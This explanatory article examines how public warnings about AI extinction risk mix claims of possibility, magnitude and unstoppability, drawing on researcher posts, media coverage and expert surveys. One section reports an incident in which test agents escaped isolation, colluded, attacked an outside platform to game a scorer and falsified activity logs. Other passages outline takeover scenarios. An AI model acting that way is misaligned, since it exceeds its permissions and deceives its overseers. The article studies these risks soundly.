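# Three claims in public statements about AI risk: that harm could occur, that the risk is large, and that humanity could not stop it

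## The three claims, and the September 2026 warning that joined them

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often contain three separate claims. The possibility claim is that AI could cause a given harm, with no indication of how likely the harm is. The magnitude claim is that the risk is large, because the harm is likely, very severe, or both. The unstoppability claim is that humanity could not stop it, where "it" may be the building of dangerous AI or an AI system that already exists. Speakers tend not to separate the claims, and listeners tend to mistake one for another. Both happened on 8 and 9 September 2026, when three researchers from one AI company posted warnings.

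Jacob Coxon, aged 27, wrote first, announcing on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its competitor OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In a thread that South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) reproduced at length, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Coxon wrote that the people trying to build it "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that many executives express a fear in private that they tone down for the press.

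Earlier resignations over safety had drawn far less attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The argument may not have been new, but this time people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, posted his own thread in a personal capacity, and their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

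### Hubinger's reply, clause by clause

Maxwell (2026) embedded Hubinger's three-sentence post in full in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The post begins with an endorsement of Coxon and the words "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". "Could" makes this a claim about possibility, and "earnestly" marks the belief as sincere, but neither word indicates a probability. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly sign the sentence, and so could Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist whose estimate is 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

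The endorsement also covers only part of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger confirmed Coxon's report of what people in the laboratories believe. But Coxon had also written that neither company was acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

The next sentence is a magnitude claim: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger named an event (the death of all humans) and a period (ten years), and he changed "we" to "I". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* was one of the few reports to stress that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that such probabilities are not measurements. The figure has a lower bound but no upper bound, so it does not rule out a probability above 50%. Most readers will still infer that Hubinger thinks survival more likely than not, since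 someone who expected extinction would hardly choose 10% as the number to publish.

A 10% chance is a large risk when the outcome is this severe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hubinger attached no condition to the number. It appears to cover futures in which governments step in and companies slow down as well as futures in which they don't, so some of the remaining 90% may belong to cases where people saw the danger and stopped. Someone could therefore give this estimate and still think that humanity has a good deal of say in the outcome.

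Researchers call such a number a p(doom). It is the speaker's personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Speakers often don't specify the exact event, the period or their assumptions. Axios noted that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure covers extinction alone, so his p(doom) in the wider sense must be at least as high. Marks meant the wider event when he wrote that the technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", but he gave no number.

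Hubinger's last sentence describes how ready one company was in September 2026. Anthropic, he wrote, does not yet have "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", nor is it "clearly on track" to do so. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Hubinger qualified his statement with "yet" and "clearly". Marks wrote in his thread that developers have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, but none that can robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

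Hubinger later narrowed the warning further. He wrote that "the risk from present models is low" (quoted by Manx Radio) and that his worry was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement" (reported in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The news site GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how such a system would kill people.

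### From "no plan" to "nobody can stop this"

Even if the builders have no plan, it follows that nobody can stop what they are building only if someone builds superintelligence, it is misaligned, and people cannot correct it or shut it down afterwards. Hubinger did not supply these premises. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, stated the first one explicitly. If "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he wrote in a post that Axios quoted, he expects humanity to "permanently lose control of it". This conditional estimate comes close to claiming that a finished system would be unstoppable, but it leaves open whether anyone has to finish one.

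None of the three Anthropic posts claims that people cannot stop the building of AI. Coxon and Marks both wrote as if people could still change the outcome. Coxon was optimistic about coordination. He thought recent incidents had made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to pace their work, and he wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", though he did not think the world was on track to prevent one. He ended by asking laboratory researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and he plainly wanted them to answer no. Fortune complained that the post left the public unsure what to do next, though it does name measures. Marks reported that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and said he stayed because he hoped his work would make extinction less likely.

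Some readers heard it anyway. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport described the researchers as building a weapon that "they likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying", and wrote that they had declared "no interest in stopping". He quoted the opening of Marks's thread but left out the later point about staff who want to slow down, which contradicts the second charge. Newport thought the companies could stop with almost no loss of revenue, but a commenter on the essay saw "no way out of this one".

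The newsletter writer Jack Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same posts. He judged the problem much more solvable than nuclear war, because a small number of American companies are at the frontier and their own employees were objecting in public.

The posts give the gloomier reading some support. Coxon and Marks both described companies that continue because they expect less responsible rivals to carry on without them. The Next Web called this a trap, in which nobody believes they can stop unilaterally. That claim is about what one company can achieve alone. Coxon was hopeful about the separate question of whether several companies could stop together, or governments could make them.

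### Three senses of "doomer"

The label "AI doomer", which people mostly use as an insult, has three senses, which differ in similar ways. In the mildest sense, a doomer is someone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies fit that description. The word can also mean someone who thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, are the usual examples. Finally, it can mean someone who thinks extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting. This sense is familiar from arguments about climate change, but few people hold the corresponding view about AI.

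The senses of "doomer" match the three claims closely but not exactly. Even the mildest sense goes a little beyond the possibility claim, because "plausible enough to act on" already involves a judgement about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is highly probable makes a strong magnitude claim without the fatalism. The label also classifies people rather than statements, and one person can make several of the claims. Lichtenberg's title calls Coxon's resignation an "AI doomer moment", which is fair in the mildest sense of the word but wrong in the fatalistic one.

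Part of the trouble is the word "doom". In ordinary English, "doomed" means certain to come to a bad end, but a p(doom) of 10% leaves a 90% chance of avoiding one. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed replacing the label with bands of probability, with "AGI-wary" for a p(doom) of around 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for around 20 to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) Hubinger's "more than 10%" would make him at least "AGI-wary". Bensinger has separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI, which the word "doomer" tends to blur with views on how likely extinction is.

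### How reports changed the claim

Many people learned of the posts through headlines, few of which kept the claims as the researchers had made them. The simplest change was to drop the number, as Axios did in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. That title made only the possibility claim, although the article quoted all three researchers and said that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat. Newsradio 600 KOGO, a San Diego station, went further in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), replacing Hubinger's probability and ten-year period with "soon".

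Other editors kept the number but misstated what it referred to. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) puts the probability and the "could" in one phrase. Taken literally, that means a chance of more than 10% that extinction is possible, whereas Hubinger was sure it was possible and gave the 10% as the chance of its happening. Most readers will have understood what was meant, but the wording combines two claims that Hubinger had put in separate sentences. Maxwell's headline gives a flat 10%, which turns a minimum into a point estimate and makes a personal opinion sound more like a fact. The summary under it makes the figure conditional by adding "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post did not attach to it.

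The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, combines details about two men as if they were one person and leaves out the probability. Coxon, the researcher who quit, worked on pretraining and spoke of the end of the decade. The year 2036 comes from adding Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to 2026, and Hubinger had not quit. The article's text gives the probability and attributes it to the right man.

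Reporters also changed the claim in the body of articles, sometimes making it milder. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that "some" people in AI development believed it could "threaten human life". Coxon had written about the people building AI in general, and about everyone dying. Axios described the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which reduces a claim that the risk is large to a claim that it exists. But reporters mostly made the statement about readiness stronger. In describing progress towards a plan, The Next Web replaced "not clearly on track" with "not on a path to finding one", which dropped the hedge. Axios turned the lack of an alignment plan into the lack of any plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is broader because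 people might control a system by means other than giving it the right aims.

The three claims need different evidence and support different responses. Showing that a catastrophe could happen is a reason to investigate. To decide how much is worth giving up to avoid it, a government also needs an estimate of how large the risk is. If nobody could stop the building of dangerous AI, there would be little point in asking a government to try.

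## The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe

People who say that AI "could" cause a catastrophe may be relying on very different amounts of evidence. At its weakest, the word means only that nothing known rules the catastrophe out. The claim is stronger if someone can describe a series of steps that leads from the present world to the catastrophe and includes nothing plainly impossible. It is stronger still if people have observed each step separately, even if never in sequence. It is strongest if the whole sequence has already happened on a small scale, and the only open question is whether it can happen on a larger one.

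Ordinary harm from AI meets the strongest standard. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, cites facial recognition that can track individuals and generated videos of events that never happened. Human extinction is much lower on the scale. Nothing known rules it out, several writers have described routes to it, and people have observed some of the steps. It may be unable to meet the strongest standard even in principle, because humanity can't go extinct on a small scale. A disaster that kills a million people leaves billions who can respond to it, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would be left.

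Proof that AI can cause ordinary harm does not establish a risk of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path from harm to extinction into stages: an AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and survival or recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence. If AI caused a financial collapse or a regional war, that would confirm the early stages but provide little evidence about the last one, since people live far apart and many could adapt even after their institutions had gone.

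Sienicki and Sienicki considered three permanent outcomes: extinction, loss of control, and a collapse of civilisation that some people survive but that can't be reversed. Loss of control could happen without a disaster if people handed over decisions one at a time until they could no longer take them back. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both critics and proponents used terms such as "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Someone who agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a very bad accident, might therefore seem to agree that it could cause extinction.

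### The dispute over extinction

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, has argued that people who call AI an extinction risk should explain how the extinction would happen. This is a reasonable demand, since it is hard to say which precautions would help without knowing the mechanism. A common reply is that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But this reply assumes that AI will have a similar advantage over humans, and that the world is enough like chess for that advantage to be decisive.

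Swoboda and colleagues identified two main routes to catastrophe in the literature. The first is accidents and misuse, especially the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The second, which gets more attention, involves an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. In this scenario, developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the system ends up with a goal they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system is likely to seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. Recursive self-improvement then makes it superintelligent. When people notice the problem and try to correct it, the system resists, and by then it is capable enough to prevent them.

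These steps could lead to people losing control of AI, but they don't explain how everyone would die. Some steps also have more support than others. Researchers have documented many systems that pursued a badly specified goal, but nobody has seen a system make itself so capable that people could not regain control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them. Their search dates from September 2024 and left out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place. They argued that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. That argument applies better to the later steps than to the early ones, some of which researchers can test.

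Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They did not consider whether it would try to. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

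The team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, because there are too few to irradiate all the farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but large enough quantities of much more potent greenhouse gases would not.

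The hypothesis therefore did not survive intact. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but also that it is "not absurd to say it could" happen. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective and gain control of the relevant physical systems. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and then keep operating after society had collapsed. The article is easy to take for a denial that AI could kill everyone, but it actually supplies possible routes and reasons to think them difficult. (Vermeer did not think that the possibility justified shutting AI development down.)

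Richards and colleagues had a different reason for doubt. They called extinction by a superintelligent AI "not an impossibility" but extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for its power, chips and networks. A superintelligent system would presumably understand this and protect the people who kept it running. To manage without them it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. All of these people accept the weakest form of the possibility claim, and their disagreement with those who issue warnings is about the size of the risk.

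Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that many genocides needed only simple technology once the killers had control of a population. It adds that an AI with lasting control would have no reason to hurry. If this is right, isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle, and an AI's dependence on people would protect them only until machines could replace them. But the argument depends on whether an AI could take control and keep it, and therefore on whether people could stop it.

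The opportunities to intervene that Richards and colleagues described would help only if people recognised them and acted. Companies might automate mines and factories for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone treating a particular step as a warning. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that sceptics used to object that arguments about AI required companies to obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power "magically", and that companies then obtained it by normal means. This is a good reason to distrust quick dismissals of steps that seem implausible, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps will be as easy.

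Sienicki and Sienicki offered a formula that helps to show how much the physical argument can settle. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be any of the three permanent outcomes. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three if C occurs. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Vermeer's evidence about survivors bears on only part of Q, since survivors might be unable to rebuild. It does not affect the last term, which includes a gradual and permanent loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 10% and Q is 99%. The first term is then only 0.1%, but the total could be far higher if gradual loss of control were likely. Someone can therefore be right about how hard it is to kill everyone and still underestimate the risk of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki gave no estimates of their own, and the formula cannot show that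 any of the outcomes will happen.

### The Hugging Face incident as evidence about precursors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

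OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents sought a passing score anyway, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for clues about how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. Some agents also falsified small parts of their own activity records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not human investigators.

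The incident is proof, by the strongest standard, that AI agents can escape their intended isolation, cooperate without permission and attack an outside organisation. Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI include these steps, which critics could once call purely hypothetical. Because the steps occurred together, the incident is better evidence about the early stages of losing control than separate laboratory demonstrations would be.

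The incident did not demonstrate the later part of the claim, because nothing the agents did came close to killing anyone. They were trying to pass a test. In the period that METR studied, they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and they had lost access to Hugging Face by 13 July. For the test, OpenAI had also switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it had arisen in training. Its findings are also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the very long transcripts and caught it making mistakes.

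One of the investigators drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that, measured from the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes progress towards takeover, though a reader could easily mistake it for the probability of one. To get the rest of the way, agents would have to establish a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and gain control of the company as its staff delegated more work. They could then seize power from governments and armed forces that had come to depend on AI. Cotra thought that agents would probably be capable of the first of these steps within six months and called the rest plausible. Progress towards takeover is hard to estimate, however,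 because the most difficult part may still be ahead.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejected this way of talking about the incident. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented it. She argued that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. If Khlaaf is right, the incident is poor evidence that AI is unstoppable. It is still evidence of what AI could do, because a leading company failed to prevent an avoidable accident. The danger also does not depend on the agents having intentions in the human sense. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reported that people worried about existential risk took the incident as something of a vindication. That is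 fair for their warnings about uncontrolled agents, but not for a forecast of extinction.

### How people use and hear "can"

Even a speaker who chooses "could" carefully may give listeners the wrong impression. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) reports five experiments, four of which tested how people use "can" and "will". Participants saw how much some feature of a product varied and wrote natural sentences about it with one of the two words. If laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. They kept "can" for the maximum, which few batteries reach. In the fifth experiment, however, people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes.

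*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports the same pattern in five experiments with forecasts of global warming, sea-level rise and related matters. The pattern appeared in Norwegian and English, and with "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can".

*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews earlier work showing that people call an outcome "possible" when it has a 5 to 10% chance, although they typically interpret the word as meaning about 50%. Sometimes the same person does both. In a 2017 experiment, participants looked at a range of projections and chose a sea-level rise of 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10%, as "possible". They later estimated its chance at 50%.

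Juanchich and colleagues then ran eight experiments that narrowed the finding. In one, 114 British residents saw charts of battery life and of how much jeans shrank in the wash, and chose both an outcome and the words to describe its probability. Only about 15% of their statements described an extreme outcome, and most described the most common one. The preference for extremes therefore seems to be tied to particular words, such as "can" and "possible". Participants still overestimated how likely their chosen outcomes were, so that error is not limited to those words. In other experiments, people judged extreme predictions less useful but more interesting than typical ones.

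Juanchich and colleagues tested whether some of the overestimation might arise because listeners take "can last 3.5 hours" to mean "at most 3.5 hours", which would justify a higher estimate because it covers a range of outcomes rather than one exact figure. Only a minority of participants interpreted predictions as limits, and those who did gave no higher estimates than the others.

"AI could kill all humans" resembles the sentence about the battery, because everyone dying is the worst outcome on a scale of harm. A listener who hears it without a number, as readers of one Axios headline did, may well infer a higher probability than the speaker intended. However, these experiments did not ask about AI, and their participants usually had a chart of known frequencies when they chose their words. No such chart exists for extinction, and many listeners already have firm views about whether it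 is plausible. The direction of the error is therefore more likely to apply to AI than the figure of 50%.

Using "unlikely" instead can cause a different misunderstanding. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports research on climate forecasts in which participants imagined scientists at a round-table discussion. Participants more often thought a scientist was expressing disagreement when the scientist used negative wording such as "unlikely".

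## The claim that the risk is large

People use the word "risk" in two ways. In everyday speech, a large risk is usually a likely one. Insurers and engineers more often multiply the probability of a harm by its severity to get an expected loss, so an unlikely event can be a large risk if it is severe enough. Most people would call an event with a 1% chance unlikely. If that event is AI killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later.

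Two people can therefore share an estimate and disagree about whether the risk is large. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) says this bewildered experts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats even a 5% chance of killing everyone as far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* sets an even lower threshold, a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. That 1% is the chance of building the technology, so the chance of extinction could be much smaller.

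Surveys have the same ambiguity. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked lower. Respondents presumably thought false information was more likely rather than more harmful, but Grace and colleagues noted that their data cannot separate likelihood from severity.

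Warnings in words can be just as hard to interpret. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The harm he describes is clearly severe, but "meaningful" could mean a probability of 1% or 40%.

### What a p(doom) figure must specify

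To compare one p(doom) with another, readers need to know the event, the period, the conditions and whose judgement each figure is. The table lists Hubinger's figure alongside some from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Whose judgement | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | More than 10% | All humans die | The next decade | None stated |
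| Paul Christiano (2023) | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | About 20% | She herself dies because of AI | Before 2100 | None stated |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI (2024) | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | Undefined | AI is more capable than humans and probably runs critical infrastructure |

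Christiano's 46% is more than double his 20% because it also covers futures in which most people are still alive but humanity has lost something it can't get back. Those futures account for at least 26 percentage points. Many readers would assume that a headline giving his "46% chance of doom" referred to death.

Christiano's 20% also can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%. Hubinger's figure is the chance that everyone dies within ten years of September 2026. Christiano's also covers outcomes in which some people survive, its ten years start when someone builds powerful AI, and it is conditional on that happening. A person who accepted Christiano's figure but saw only an even chance of powerful AI this century would put the overall risk nearer 10%.

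The period matters because a probability accumulates over time. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year, whereas a 10% chance by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. The event also often covers several different outcomes. *Varieties of doom* compares doom to an onion, with some layers less bad than death and some worse, and suggests that people seem to agree more than they do because they slide between the layers.

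The conditions behind a risk estimate are the easiest part to leave out. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists many single p(doom) figures but objects to them for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. If most speakers mean that the world won't, but listeners think they mean it can't, the numbers could discourage efforts that would have worked. The paper suggests giving several probabilities instead, each assuming a different response from society.

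Malcolm Sharpe raised a related difficulty in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A forecaster can estimate the risk from an asteroid by leaving out anything people might do to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the hazard, and companies make their systems more controllable just to sell them. Sharpe thought this made probabilities of AI catastrophe entirely useless. That goes too far, since a forecaster can describe two possible futures and estimate the risk in each without deciding which one counts as doing nothing.

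Even a careful forecasting group can misdescribe what a number measures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It restored the original wording in November 2025 after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

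### What surveys of AI researchers found

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They published the results in 2025 but collected the answers in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They asked all respondents about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

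| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, has "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

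Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers differed less than the medians did, with 51% of people giving 10% or more when asked about losing control and 47% when asked about AI advances in general. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them give 10% or more. Different people answered each question, so some of the difference could be chance.

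The choice between mean and median matters more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general question about AI advances, over three times the median, because some respondents gave very high answers. The paper also reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question, with a median between 40% and 60% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the first group. The adapted question also included a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which probably made it more conditional. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap was due to the wording.

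Wording had its largest effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, although the questions also differed in other ways. Anyone who uses such forecasts to estimate p(doom) by a given date could have the timing wrong by decades, apart from any error about whether the AI is dangerous.

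Early headlines about the survey also simplified the outcome by leaving out permanent disempowerment, which the questions had included along with extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". Grace, who leads AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, has acknowledged that the survey can't show how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

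Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 15% of those contacted responded, and that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence that the 5% figure is accurate, because people who have barely considered a question may say "5%" to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

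An experiment that Grace discussed adds to this doubt. When researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X", the estimates of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace answered that, to her knowledge, nobody had replicated the finding, and that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She added that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. These are fair replies, but so large an effect is a reason to treat the 5% as a rough expression of concern.

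AI Impacts has since published a survey wave from 2024, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey, which the institute ran with its panel in May and June 2026. The institute defined the event as a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The figures rise to 5% and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

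Hubinger is much more worried than the typical member of this panel. He was predicting a narrower event by an earlier date, so anyone who shared the panel's views would give it a lower probability than the panel gave the wider one. His "more than 10%" is instead over twice the panel's 5% by 2050, and that 5% already assumes rapid progress. (The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack in July.)

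The same panel thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. A warning that this risk is "large" would be based on its probability, while a similar warning about the death of a tenth of humanity would be based mainly on severity.

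*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People can hold this policy preference with very different estimates of the probability of harm.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied, mostly academic researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive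 to preserve itself.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" (the tendency to seek resources and avoid being switched off, whatever the goal) or knew only the name. Field concluded that communication about safety should prioritise explaining such ideas better. But the survey can't show that learning about them makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. The safety researchers in the sample, only about ten people and mostly from one fellowship programme, knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

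Field's results also show that a general statement of concern is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could coherently hold both views if they thought a catastrophe unlikely but very severe.

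### The case against using the numbers in policy

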